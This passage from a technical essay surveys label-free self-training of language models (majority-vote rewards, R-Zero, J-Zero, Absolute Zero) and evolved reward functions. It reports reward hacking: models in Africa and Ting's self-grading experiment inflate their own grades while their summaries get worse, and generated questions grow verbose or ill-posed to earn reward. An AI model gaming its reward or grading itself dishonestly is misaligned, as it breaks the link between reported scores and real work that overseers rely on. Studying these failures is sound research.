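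Even so, correct labels led to better results. Over the same 20 steps, the accuracy of a 64-sample majority on MATH500 rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote labels and to 84.5% with correct ones. The errors of successive updates also added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The experiment ended long before the stage at which Shafayat and colleagues saw a collapse, so it explains the early gains better than the collapse. One plausible link between the two is that a habit of answering "1" to everything produces the same error on every question, so the errors reinforce each other and a larger batch doesn't remove them.

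### Stopping early, easier questions and fixed labels

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy starts to fall. Shafayat and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all their held-out tests, and that the correct answers to 1% of the DAPO problems were enough to locate the peak. These answers never enter the reward, so training does not directly reward the model for exploiting them.

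Training on easier questions also helped. When Shafayat and colleagues used only the easiest third of DAPO, accuracy did not collapse in three passes through the data, and it reached about the same level as when they trained on the full set with correct answers. They could select these questions without labels by choosing those on which the original model's answers agreed most often. But the reward quickly settled near 0.9, which left little to learn from. They suggest this is probably why the model didn't learn to exploit the reward, and acknowledge that longer training might still cause a collapse.

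A third option is to fix the labels in advance. The original model votes once on each question, and later versions train on those stored answers. Further training can't change these labels, so giving a constant answer no longer guarantees a high reward. Shafayat and colleagues found this much more stable than fresh voting, with comparable accuracy. In experiments by Wilson and colleagues, however, labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but produced far less of the correct update. Stored labels also keep their original mistakes however much the model improves, so they suit short runs better than long ones.

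Yang and colleagues keep fresh votes but give less weight to questions whose samples contain very few distinct answers. This weighting and a more elaborate voting method together raised TTRL's score from 52.3% to 56.5% on one set of competition problems, but only from 22.1% to 23.5% on the 2024 AIME. The AIME has 30 problems, so the second gain is less than half a problem.

### Labels from paraphrases and slower copies

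Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tried to make the labels more independent of the answers they are used to reward. In the first version of their method, Co-rewarding, another model rewords each question. The majority answer to the original question becomes the label for the reworded one, and vice versa. A mistake caused by one wording then earns less reward, because the other wording may not cause it.

The second version takes its labels from a teacher, a slowly changing average of the model's past weights. After each step, the teacher's weights move a small fraction of the way toward the current model's, about 1% early in training and 0.01% near the end. The teacher can therefore improve with the model, but a sudden change in the model's answers hardly affects the labels at first. The third version combines the two methods by using the teacher's answer to one wording of a question as the label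 for the other wording.

The table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen3-4B-Base solved after training on about 14,000 DAPO problems. GSM8K contains primary-school word problems, while AMC and AIME contain competition problems.

| Source of the reward | MATH500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.2 | 26.2 | 21.1 | 4.6 |
| Correct answers | 83.6 | 85.1 | 52.9 | 20.6 |
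| Majority vote | 73.4 | 64.1 | 40.8 | 9.2 |
| Self-certainty | 68.4 | 44.8 | 35.4 | 8.9 |
| Low entropy | 76.6 | 82.8 | 43.4 | 12.8 |
| Paraphrases | 73.8 | 75.9 | 43.8 | 10.6 |
| Slow teacher | 77.8 | 91.9 | 48.5 | 14.3 |
| Paraphrases and slow teacher | 79.2 | 90.5 | 49.0 | 15.1 |

The slow teacher did better than the older label-free methods on all four tests. It also beat training with correct answers on GSM8K, but training with correct answers did clearly better on the other three tests. The GSM8K result needs some caution, because a model that solves 71% of MATH500 but only 26% of GSM8K's primary-school problems is probably failing at something other than arithmetic, such as presenting its answer in the expected form, and it can learn that from almost any reward. The advantage over older methods was less consistent with a larger model, for which self-certainty, one of the older methods,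 scored 82.0% on MATH500 and the three versions of Co-rewarding scored between 78.4% and 81.6%.

Paraphrasing prevented collapse when the model trained on the MATH problems but not when it trained on DAPO. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest this may be because the MATH questions can be reworded in more varied ways. A more basic limitation of paraphrasing is that a model that answers "0" to every question will agree with itself however the questions are worded.

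The slow teacher avoided collapse on both collections, and its labels became steadily more accurate during training. With a teacher that never changed, label accuracy stayed almost flat, and the larger model's final score on GSM8K was 88.4%, compared with 94.0% with the slow teacher. With ordinary majority voting, label accuracy rose briefly and then fell almost to zero. This is good evidence that delaying the feedback from answers to labels helps, but the teacher is still made from the model's own past weights, so it would learn a constant answer if the model kept giving one for long enough. The runs lasted only about 300 steps, so they provide little evidence about whether the slow teacher would keep preventing collapse in much longer training.

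Zhang, Yao and colleagues based the reward on the reasoning as well as the final answer. They measured the probability the model gave each candidate answer after every step of a solution. In correct solutions, the final answer tended to become the most likely one early and stay that way, while in incorrect solutions the most likely answer kept changing for longer. They rewarded early, consistent support for the final answer and added a bonus for less predictable reasoning to keep the solutions varied. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters trained this way scored 51.2% on MATH500, close to the 51.8% from training with correct answers. This reward makes cheating harder but doesn't rule it out, because a model that favoured "0" from the start would also look perfectly consistent.

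### When a model grades its own answers

Self-grading makes the reward especially easy to raise, because the model can write a higher number. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, studied this as a form of wireheading, in which an agent manipulates the measurement of its reward instead of doing the task. They give a short proof that this manipulation leads to more reward. Suppose honest work receives a reward of at most r on average, where r is less than 1, and the model can always award itself 1. Then, whatever happens later, choosing the top grade now is worth at least 1 − r more than doing the task honestly.

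They trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on three tasks. The models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, solved single-digit arithmetic problems, and wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles. An automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary served as the accuracy score for the summaries. The experiment had three conditions:

- *Control*: the model answers, and the reward is its accuracy.
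- *Honest*: the model answers and grades itself, but the reward is still its accuracy.
- *Selfgrade*: the model answers and grades itself, and the reward is its grade.

The last two conditions use the same prompts, so a difference between them comes from whether the grade determines the reward, not from the act of grading. On the summaries, the Llama model's reward in the Selfgrade condition climbed to about 0.95, while its accuracy was about 0.05. In the Control condition, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Letting the model's grade determine its reward therefore made its summaries worse as well as raising its grades.

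Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. In the Selfgrade condition, it was about 0.92 for summaries and 0.20 for film reviews. In the Honest condition, where grades had no effect on the reward, it was about 0.55 for summaries and close to zero or negative for the other tasks. Some of that 0.55 may reflect the measure of accuracy, since a good summary can share few words with the reference. The extra inflation in the Selfgrade condition is better evidence of wireheading.

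Models that inflated their grades did not always stop doing the task. In the Selfgrade condition, Mistral-7B gave itself inflated grades but still solved 75% of the arithmetic problems. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat honest work and inflated grades as two separate sources of reward. But the reward in this condition did not depend on the answer, so the model may instead have kept its arithmetic ability because training did not push against it.

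The experiment is an extreme case because each update reinforced the tokens of the grade as well as those of the answer. A model that gave itself a high grade therefore learned directly to give high grades. Engineers can avoid this by reinforcing only the answer and using a frozen copy of the model to grade it. The model can then raise its reward only by changing its answers, though these can still exploit the grader's errors, as with any fixed reward model.

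## Tasks and opponents that change with the agent

A model that rewards its own answers can still practise on fixed questions. Other training loops also change the questions, or replace them with an opponent that is learning too. The aim is an arms race in which each side's progress makes the test harder for the other, so that the agent always practises on something slightly beyond its ability. The drawback is that the agent's score then depends on questions or an opponent that also change.

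### Relative fitness

In competitive co-evolution, an individual's fitness depends on its results against its current opponents, so researchers call it relative fitness. Suppose players A and B have strengths a and b, which start out equal, and A beats B with probability σ(a − b).

| Change in A's strength | Change in B's strength | A's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | +2 | 50% |
| +1 | +2 | 27% |
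| −1 | −2 | 73% |

A improves in the first two rows, but its score stays level in one and falls in the other. In the last row, A gets worse but wins more often. Nobody could distinguish these cases using only the results of A's games against B.

Relative fitness can still work well. In 1998, Pollack and Blair started with a backgammon network whose weights were all zero and played it against a slightly mutated copy of itself. Whenever the copy won, they changed the network's weights. Repeating this produced a competitive player without any human games. They credited the co-evolutionary set-up and the dynamics of backgammon more than the learning method, which was simple hill-climbing. The dice probably help, since they often lead to positions that neither side would have chosen.

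### How an arms race fails

In most games, experimenters cannot easily tell whether a population is really improving. Watson and Pollack therefore invented "numbers games" in 2001, in which each individual is one or more numbers. Experimenters can see an individual's true quality directly, but selection depends only on wins and losses.

In one version, each individual has two numbers. Two individuals are compared on the number where they differ less, and the higher value wins. Take P = (6, 8), Q = (2, 9) and R = (3, 6). Q beats P on the second number, 9 to 8. R beats Q on the first, 3 to 2. P beats R on the second, 8 to 6. A population can therefore move from P to Q to R, beating its predecessor each time, while the sum of its two numbers falls from 14 to 11 to 9. Since P beats R, P can then return and the cycle can repeat.

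A second failure is *loss of gradient*, which occurs when one side always wins. Suppose each individual is a number and the higher number wins. If one population has values from 60 to 70 and the other from 20 to 30, every member of the second loses every game, so selection doesn't favour 30 over 20. It doesn't favour 70 over 60 either, because both win every game. Language models trained with GRPO can get stuck in much the same way. *The Chase Is the Curriculum, the Capture Anchors the Credit* (2026) notes that a group of answers that all fail provides no learning signal.

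The two sides can also settle into a *mediocre stable state*, in which neither has any reason to improve. If both benefit, this amounts to collusion, even if neither intends it. In 1998, Ficici and Pollack studied the problem using programs that generated strings of symbols and two populations that tried to predict them. A generator earned reward for being predictable to the "friendly" predictors and unpredictable to the "hostile" ones. With only friendly predictors, it could repeat one symbol forever and both sides would score perfectly. If all the predictors were hostile, it could produce strings too irregular to learn. Using both kinds of predictor favors patterns that are hard but learnable. Language-model systems that write their own tasks try to reach a similar level of difficulty through the task writer's reward.

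### Code tasks with answers from execution

*Absolute Zero* (2025) uses one language model in two roles, as a proposer that writes programming tasks and a solver that attempts them. A computer runs each proposed program to check that it works and to record its output. The solver then faces one of three kinds of task:

- *Deduction*: given a program and its input, predict the output.
- *Abduction*: given a program and its output, find an input that produces it.
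- *Induction*: given examples of inputs and outputs, write the program.

The recorded run provides the grounding. If all of the solver's answers agree on the wrong output, they all earn zero.

In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang et al., 2025), the proposer's reward is 1 − p, where p is the solver's success rate on the task, or zero if the solver never succeeds. A task solved one time in ten earns 0.9, and a task solved every time earns nothing. Without the zero reward for unsolved tasks, the proposer could do best by writing impossible ones, which would leave the solver with no gradient.

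Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, studied this system using models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They took 800 deduction tasks from different stages of training and had the 7-billion-parameter model answer each one eight times, both before and after training. Tasks from later in training were harder and drew longer answers, so the curriculum did advance.

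At the same time, the model's outputs became less varied. Entropy fell in both roles, though it stayed higher for the proposer than for the solver. Freezing the proposer slowed this decline, probably because the model was then trained in only one role.

The trained model did better than the original when each had only a few attempts at a benchmark problem. With many attempts, the original did slightly better, though not statistically significantly. Chae and colleagues conclude that training mostly raises the probability of solutions the model could already produce. They also argue formally that self-play can't reach solutions outside the original model's range. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so I read this as a practical limit on what sampling will find.

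### Questions with answers from a vote

Most subjects have no interpreter to run, so Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, replaced code execution with the solver's own majority vote. They start with two copies of one model, called the Challenger and the Solver, and repeat three steps:

1. With the Solver frozen, train the Challenger to write mathematics questions that divide the Solver's answers.
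2. Have the Challenger write 8,000 questions and the Solver answer each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, and the question stays in the training set if between three and seven answers match it.
3. Train the Solver on the remaining questions, with TTRL's reward for matching the pseudo-label.

If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the Challenger's reward is

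1 − 2|p − 0.5|,

less a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The reward peaks at p = 0.5, where the Solver's rewards of 0 and 1 vary most and so provide the most information for GRPO. But p measures agreement, and nothing in the formula asks whether the common answer is right or whether the question has an answer at all. The table works through some invented cases, leaving out the penalty for repetition.

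| Question | The Solver's ten answers | p | Challenger's reward | Kept for training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 right, 1 wrong | 0.9 | 0.2 | No |
| Hard | 5 right, 5 different wrong ones | 0.5 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Contains a common trap | 6 with the same mistake, 4 right | 0.6 | 0.8 | Yes, with a wrong label |
| Lacks a necessary fact | 5 with the same guess, 5 others | 0.5 | 1.0 | Yes, with a made-up label |
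| Hopelessly vague | 2 alike, 8 others | 0.2 | 0.4 | No |

An ill-posed question with 50% agreement therefore earns the maximum reward, just as a good hard question does. For example, the Challenger could ask for the price of three pens without giving the price of one. If half the Solver's answers assume $2 a pen, "$6" counts as the correct answer. Huang and colleagues filter out questions with very low agreement, which they argue are often ambiguous. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 26.7% on three general reasoning benchmarks when trained without the filter, compared with 31.2% with it and 26.3% before training. However, the filter cannot detect an ill-posed question that has one obvious guess.

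*R-Zero* also sampled 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and compared their pseudo-labels with GPT-4o's answers. The table shows the results alongside the mathematics averages from the paper's project page.

| Round | Pseudo-labels that match GPT-4o | Average on seven mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 42.6% |
| 1 | 79.0% | 48.1% |
| 2 | 69.0% | 48.4% |
| 3 | 63.0% | 49.1% |

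With 200 questions per round, sampling error can't explain the fall from 79% to 63%, although it could explain the last step, from 69% to 63%. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, probably more on harder questions, so its errors may account for part of the decline. The questions did get harder, as the Solver from round 1 matched GPT-4o's answers on 59% of the first set and 47% of the third.

Average benchmark scores rose for three rounds even as the labels got less accurate, with most of the gain in the first round, then fell to 46.5% in the fourth. A smaller, 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after one round. Huang and colleagues call the falling label accuracy a potential bottleneck. This is plausible, but it may not be the cause of the decline, since wrong pseudo-labels can still produce useful updates if their errors are unrelated.

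### Different wording, the same skills

The decline may also occur because the Challenger keeps generating the same kinds of problems. R-Zero's repetition penalty compares the words of questions within one batch. A puzzle about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits shares few words with one about cars and their wheels, but both need the same pair of equations. The penalty also doesn't apply to questions repeated from the previous round.

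*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) checked for both kinds of repetition. GPT-4o compared each new question with its three nearest neighbours from earlier rounds. Under R-Zero, the share of new questions that essentially repeated an old one rose from 71% to 84%, even as the repetition penalty fell. This is over-optimisation of the diversity score, because the questions scored as more varied while offering narrower practice.

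R-Diverse compares questions by method instead of wording. A separate code model turns each question into a short program with its names removed, so that apples become x, and a second model converts the program into a vector. The system stores the vectors from every round and penalises a new question if its similarity to the closest one exceeds 0.5, or if its average similarity to all of them exceeds 0.25. The penalty is half of each excess, added together. A question with a closest match of 0.8 and an average of 0.35 therefore loses 0.2 points, while the reward for difficulty is at most 0.5. Old questions also make up 30% of the Solver's training set.

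With Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Zero's mathematics average fell from 49.1% in round 3 to 42.9% in round 5, almost back to the untrained model's score. R-Diverse was still improving in round 5, when it reached 52.6%. That score dropped to 49.6% without the memory of earlier rounds and to 50.5% without the comparison by method. R-Diverse also trains on majority votes, so voting alone does not make a collapse within five rounds inevitable. However, Li and colleagues did not report the accuracy of its pseudo-labels, which may also have improved because the questions were more varied.

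Their data also give an example of relative fitness. The Solver's accuracy on the first round's questions rose from 47.5% before training to 60.5% after five rounds. But in each round, the latest Solver answered between 47% and 51% of the new Challenger's questions correctly, so its scores against the current Challenger didn't reflect this progress.

Under R-Diverse, repetition fell from 59% to 53%, so more than half of the new questions still repeated old ones. The Challenger also trains against two fixed scorers, the code model and the vector model. Given enough rounds, it could learn to write questions that teach the same thing even though their programs look different. GPT-4o's judgements are better evidence than the similarity scores because they were not used in the reward.

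### A small set of human questions

Yu and colleagues also observed that the variety of R-Zero's questions, measured using pairs of neighbouring words, fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It then recovered, but only as the questions became very long, and longer text contains more different word pairs. They call this reward hacking through verbosity. Their curves show variety, length and difficulty, but not the reward that long questions earned, so it is plausible but unproven that the Challenger wrote longer questions because they earned more reward.

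Their remedy, R-Few, uses a small sample of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions from the web. The Challenger receives zero to five of these examples each time it writes a question. The Solver trains on medium-difficulty questions, both human and generated. With R-Few, question length and variety stayed stable. The table gives averages over nine mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks.

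| Training | Human questions | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few, 1% | About 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few, 5% | About 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| General-Reasoner | 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

General-Reasoner was trained on the whole collection of human questions. With 5% of those questions, the larger R-Few model matched General-Reasoner, while the smaller one remained 3.6 points behind. R-Few uses the human questions both as examples for the Challenger and as training data for the Solver, and no reported test separates the effects of these two uses. Some of the gain may therefore come from ordinary training on good questions rather than from any change in how the loop drifts.

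### A judge that changes too

For open-ended tasks such as writing or advice, a vote on the final answer makes little sense. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a reward model, the Judge, alongside the Challenger and the Solver. The Challenger earns reward for tasks on which the Solver's answers score badly, and the Solver earns reward for answers that score well.

The Challenger's reward has the same weakness as R-Zero's. An incomprehensible task also leads to bad answers, so it earns a high reward. J-Zero guards against this by training the Solver only on the tasks whose answers vary most in score. If every answer to a nonsensical task scores 0.1, the Challenger earns 0.9, but the task is unlikely to be used to train the Solver because the scores do not vary.

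To keep the Judge from learning from its own verdicts, Chu and colleagues take its training labels from the way each answer came about:

- The Solver's answer should beat the Challenger's answer to the same task, because only the Solver trains to answer well.
- An answer assembled from the Solver's solutions to smaller subtasks should beat its direct answer, because the subtasks are easier.

They tested both assumptions by asking Claude Opus 4.8, which took no part in the training, to pick the better answer in each pair. It agreed with the label on the first kind of pair 87.9% of the time in round 1 and about 66% later. It agreed on the second kind only 21.1% of the time in round 1. The assembled answers were usually worse at first, so these labels taught the Judge to prefer the worse answer. Agreement on these pairs passed 50% in round 4 and later reached roughly 70 to 80%. If the two kinds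 were equally common, about 55% of the labels in round 1 were right.

| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a frozen Judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero, Solver against Challenger pairs only | 53.2 | 18.7 |
| J-Zero, subtask pairs only | 53.7 | 19.6 |
| J-Zero, both kinds | 54.4 | 20.8 |

J-Zero kept improving for ten rounds, the longest run reported, while R-Zero peaked after two in the same experiments. A version of J-Zero with a frozen Judge kept pace with the full method for three rounds and then levelled off, so updating the Judge clearly helped. On checkable tasks, however, the frozen-Judge version already led R-Zero by 3.0 points, and updating the Judge added only 1.7 more, for a total lead of 4.7.

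That Judge is an off-the-shelf reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on preference data before J-Zero began. It therefore brings in a lot of outside information about what people like, although the paper's title describes the method as starting from zero data. Language models also grade the open-ended benchmarks, where co-training added 4.4 points. These graders and the Judge may favor the same kinds of answer, so human ratings would be a stronger test of that gain.

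### Does execution stop drift or move it into the tasks?

Execution keeps a model from earning reward by agreeing with itself on a wrong answer. It does not settle which tasks are worth practising, though, and the solver's overall objective depends on the tasks as well as the verdicts. If q(x) is the share of tasks of type x, a policy π earns on average

Σₓ q(x) · P(π solves x).

The interpreter fixes how answers are judged, while the proposer keeps changing the mix of tasks. Suppose solver A gets 90% of useful programming tasks right and 10% of pointless ones, such as predicting the result of scrambling a string 50 times. Solver B gets 60% of the useful tasks right and 50% of the pointless ones. If 80% of the tasks are useful, A scores 74% and B scores 58%. If only 20% are useful, A scores 26% and B scores 52%. This is a case of objective drift, because the ranking reverses even though every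 verdict is correct. When A is the solver, Absolute Zero's reward pushes the proposer toward pointless tasks, since a pointless task earns the proposer 0.9 and a useful one 0.1.

There is only indirect evidence that this happens in practice. Chae and colleagues measured falling entropy, which is consistent with a narrowing range of tasks, but they did not assess whether the later tasks were useful. Changing the proposer's reward may not be enough to fix the problem. When they gave Absolute Zero a reward that, like R-Zero's, peaked at a 50% success rate, entropy hardly changed and validation accuracy fell by 2%.

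Benchmark comparisons also suggest that the choice of tasks matters as much as correct answers. In the results Li and colleagues collected for Qwen3-4B-Base, Absolute Zero averaged 46.4% on mathematics, while R-Zero averaged 49.1% even though many of its labels were wrong. Absolute Zero trained on code and R-Zero on mathematics, which probably explains much of the difference. Their overall averages, which include general reasoning, were about a point apart, and were nearly equal with the 8-billion-parameter model.

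Reliable answers are still valuable. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks evaluation signals from formal verifiers at the top to a model's opinion of itself at the bottom, and finds that demonstrated improvement follows roughly the same order. But it also describes work by Lin on training models to write code, where accuracy rose and then collapsed within a single run, sometimes nearly to zero, although the reward actually checked correctness. A KL penalty did not prevent the collapse. So a reward that cannot be corrupted does not guarantee stable training, even when no proposer is changing the tasks.

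Outside material can ground the choice of tasks as well as the answers. Yu and colleagues compare R-Few with SPICE, which draws its questions and answers from a large collection of documents. SPICE averaged 51.4% with the smaller Qwen model, slightly above R-Few, and 55.4% with the larger one, slightly below R-Few with 5% of the human questions. Yu and colleagues also gave R-Few human questions from one subject at a time. Each subject's questions tended to help most on tests of that subject, so even a small human set can influence what the model learns to do.

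## Reward functions selected by evolution

Evolution can change the reward function that agents learn from, because fitter agents leave more offspring, which inherit the function with small random changes. Selection acts on the reward function only through the agent's behaviour, so it can't favour the more accurate of two functions that lead to the same behaviour.

Learning and selection can also work against each other. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) simulated agents that decided when to mate. With a reward based on energy, learning made the agents less inclined to mate, so they got better at earning reward while leaving fewer offspring. Adding a separate reward for mating removed the problem, and learning then kept alive agents that would have died out under evolution alone.

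### Inherited goals in a simulated ecosystem

Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, simulated agents that each inherited two small neural networks. The action network turns what the agent senses into a movement, and its weights change as the agent learns. The evaluation network serves as an inherited reward function. It turns the same information into one number for how good the situation is, and its weights stay fixed for life. Learning makes a move more likely if this number rises afterward and less likely if it falls.

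The agents lived among plants, predators, trees and walls. Their birth and death rates followed from their own decisions rather than being set by the researchers. Ackley and Littman found support for the idea that learning and evolution help each other, then traced the history of one successful population until it died out. They attribute its long survival partly to the Baldwin effect, in which behaviour that early generations had to learn becomes innate in later ones, because agents born closer to that behaviour lose less time learning it. They attribute its extinction partly to a phenomenon they call *shielding*.

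When agents inherit one network that sets their innate behaviour and an evaluation network that guides their learning, selection can miss faults in either. Agents with poor innate behaviour can survive by learning, and those with a poor evaluation network can survive if their innate behaviour is already good. In the second case inherited goals could decay, but one population's extinction is not enough evidence to show how often that happens.

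In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) point out that the original paper gave no measure of variation between runs. They rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials with each kind of agent, stopping each trial when the last agent died or after 2,000 steps.

| Agents | Mean survival (steps) |
|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 |
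| Learning only | 1,015 |
| Fixed random networks | 905 |
| Random movement | 864 |
| Evolution only | 837 |

The combination did best, which supports the original claim. But the learning-only agents achieved nearly two thirds of the combination's gain over fixed networks, even though they inherited nothing and selection had therefore not shaped their goals. Evolved goals seem to have added fairly little in these trials, which were too short to show whether goals decay over a long history.

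### How accurate evolved rewards become

Good goals were fairly easy to evolve in Ackley and Littman's world because the evaluation network received the agent's health and energy as inputs. Batali and Grundy made the problem harder in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (1996). Their worlds have 16 states, numbered 0 to 15, and four actions. Each state has a fitness of −1, 0 or +1, but the agent receives only the state's number in binary.

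- *Count-flip*: each action flips one of the four binary digits. States with two 1s have a fitness of +1, states with three or four have −1, and the rest have 0.
- *Mod-inc*: each action adds 0, 1, 2 or 3 to the state's number, returning to 0 after 15. Fitness repeats the cycle −1, 0, +1.
- *Small-world*: each action moves the agent forward by one, two or three states. States 0, 4, 8 and 12 have a fitness of +1, and the state after each of them has −1.

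In the first learning architecture, ff-learn, an action network chooses an action and a reinforcement network scores the resulting state between 0 and 1. A score above 0.5 makes the agent more likely to repeat the action in the same situation, and any other score makes it less likely. The reinforcement network's weights stay fixed during the agent's lifetime.

Each generation had 60 agents, and those with higher average fitness over their lives left more offspring. Offspring inherited the weights their parent was born with, not the ones it had learned. The table gives averages after 200 generations over ten runs in which agents met each state 100 times during their lives. The last column compares the reinforcement network's score for each state with the state's fitness.

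| World | Fitness, innate behaviour only | Fitness, with learning | Correlation of reward with fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count-flip | 0.69 | 0.60 | About 0.25 |
| Mod-inc | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.4 |
| Small-world | 0.44 | 0.58 | Just over 0.7 |

Learning clearly helped only in small-world, where the evolved reward was also the most accurate. Batali and Grundy explain that learning splits the problem in two: evolution identifies which states are good, and the agent learns how to reach them. In small-world, both problems are easier than evolving the right action for every state. In the other worlds, splitting the problem helps less, and learning has the drawback that the agent behaves badly while it learns. Giving the agents five times as much experience did not raise the correlations.

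A second architecture, rp-learn, learns to predict how the reinforcement network will score the result of each action and tends to choose the action with the highest predicted score. With the same amount of learning, its reward barely correlated with fitness in count-flip and mod-inc. Average fitness still reached 0.70 and 0.52 in those worlds, higher than ff-learn's, because evolution had given the agents good innate behaviour.

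Batali and Grundy then prevented agents from inheriting behaviour by giving every newborn random weights in the network that learns. Newborns still inherited the reinforcement network. Fitness fell in both architectures. In rp-learn, the evolved reward became more accurate than before, since the agents could now do well only by learning from it. In ff-learn, the correlations rose to about the same levels as before.

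### Can good innate behaviour let a reward decay?

The rp-learn result suggests that selection keeps a reward accurate only while the agent's success depends on learning from it. The Baldwin effect reduces that dependence. In one small-world run of rp-learn, agents in generation 400 performed better at birth than agents in generation 20 did once they had finished learning.

Selection pressure for an accurate reward can fall quickly as innate fitness rises. Suppose a hypothetical agent spends the first fifth of its life at its innate level of fitness, then reaches 0.6 if its reward is accurate. If the innate level is 0.2, an accurate reward raises its lifetime average by 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.32 compared with not learning. Once the innate level has evolved to 0.58, the same reward raises the average by only 0.016.

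Meanwhile, mutation continues to change the weights. In these simulations, about three quarters of offspring received normally distributed changes with a standard deviation of 0.5. Over 100 generations without selection, these changes would give each weight a standard deviation of about 0.5 × √75, or 4.3. This is three times the spread of the random weights in the first generation, so a reward that no longer mattered could soon become useless.

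This argument compares an accurate reward with no learning, but a wrong reward can still do a lot of damage. If learning from it took the well-adapted agent from 0.58 down to 0.3, the lifetime average would fall to 0.36, and selection would act strongly against that reward. For a reward to decay without being selected against, learning must therefore have little power to change the agent's behaviour, even when its innate behaviour is good.

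Batali and Grundy describe an agent whose reward had no effect on what it did in two of the 16 states, states 8 and 9. Its rp-learn network predicted almost exactly zero for every action in those states before learning, and still did afterward because training barely changes such extreme outputs in this type of network.

A third architecture, model-learn, gives a clearer example of reward values that selection does not keep accurate. It predicts the state that each action will lead to and uses the reinforcement network to score the prediction. In one evolved small-world agent, the predictions always fell between states 8 and 15, whatever the real outcome. States 0, 4 and 8 all have a fitness of +1, but this agent's reinforcement network scored them 0.004, 0.002 and 0.215. The poor scores for states 0 and 4 did no harm because the network never scored those states when the agent chose an action.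 The predictions never reached state 12 either, yet its score was about as high as state 8's, so a score can be unused without being wrong.

The experiments support the idea that selection neglects rewards the agent doesn't need, at least in one architecture, but they don't show an accurate reward becoming inaccurate after innate behaviour had taken over. The ff-learn correlations rose early and then levelled off. In small-world, the correlation rose from 0.6 at generation 50 to just over 0.7 at generation 200, while innate behaviour was also improving. A direct test would evolve such a population for much longer, then give newborn agents random action weights and measure how well they learn from the inherited reward.

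### When the best reward differs from fitness

Low correlation with fitness is not always a fault. Singh, Lewis and Barto, whose simulated agents did better with a reward that also punished thirst, treat the choice of reward as an optimisation problem of its own. If F measures the fitness of a whole life, the *optimal reward* is

R* = argmax over R of E[F(life of an agent that learns from R)],

with the average taken over the environments that the agent may face. Fitness itself can be one of the candidates for R, so the best candidate can't do worse than fitness. If every agent immediately found the behaviour that maximised its reward, no candidate could do better either. Real agents have short lives, limited information and imperfect learning rules, so a different reward may lead them to fitter behaviour.

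In small-world, one ff-learn agent can move from state 12 only to state 13, which has a fitness of −1, or to states 14 and 15, which each have a fitness of 0. A reward that copied fitness exactly would score state 13 at 0 and states 14 and 15 at 0.5. Since only scores above 0.5 count as success, every action from state 12 would count as a failure, and the agent would not settle on the safer moves. The evolved reward instead gave state 14 a score of 0.745, so the agent learned to go there and avoid state 13.

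Across all 16 states, the correlation between this agent's reward and fitness was 0.71. The reward was near the top for every state with a fitness of +1 and fairly low for every state with −1, so most of the mismatch came from neutral states. At least some of that mismatch was useful. The threshold can't fully explain the mismatch, because an rp-learn agent, which can use graded scores, evolved almost the same preferences. Batali and Grundy suggest that overvaluing a few neutral states also keeps the agent within a smaller part of the world, so it has less to learn.

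To find out whether a reward has drifted harmfully, researchers need to measure the fitness of agents that learn from it. If they instead compare the reward with fitness state by state, they may mistake a useful distortion for an error.

### Searching for a reward that helps on new tasks

Engineers can run the outer search on a computer and choose the measure of fitness themselves. Language models can now write candidate rewards as code, but in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) searched a much simpler space of twelve numbers. The tasks came from MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with keys, doors and objects. The agent had four "needs", linked to seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door or box.

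Each need hₖ starts at 0.5 and stays between 0 and 1. At every step it grows by a refill rate gₖ. If its event happens, it falls by an amount sₖ, called the relief. With wₖ for the need's weight, the total drive and the reward for a step are

V(h) = Σₖ wₖhₖ² and rₜ = V(hₜ) − V(hₜ₊₁).

The agent therefore earns reward when its drive falls, in addition to the reward for completing the task. Over an episode, the intermediate values of V cancel, so the total reward from the needs is the starting drive minus the final drive.

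Metoyer compared random search with CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that draws new candidates near the best earlier ones. Each method tried 120 reward functions. For each candidate, Metoyer used PPO to train three new agents on each of two tasks. The candidate's fitness was the agents' average *learning-curve area*, which is the success rate averaged over all of training. It runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when agents learn early. Metoyer then retested the top three candidates from each method with new random seeds and kept one per method.

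The CMA-ES reward had positive weights on all four needs. Only the need for new views refilled, so the agent was rewarded for a pickup, a drop, and a door or box movement only the first time each happened in an episode. DoorKey and UnlockPickup, the tasks used in the search, both involve picking up a key and opening a door, so these rewards could guide the agent through them. The search did not use KeyCorridor. The table gives the mean area over 20 new runs per task.

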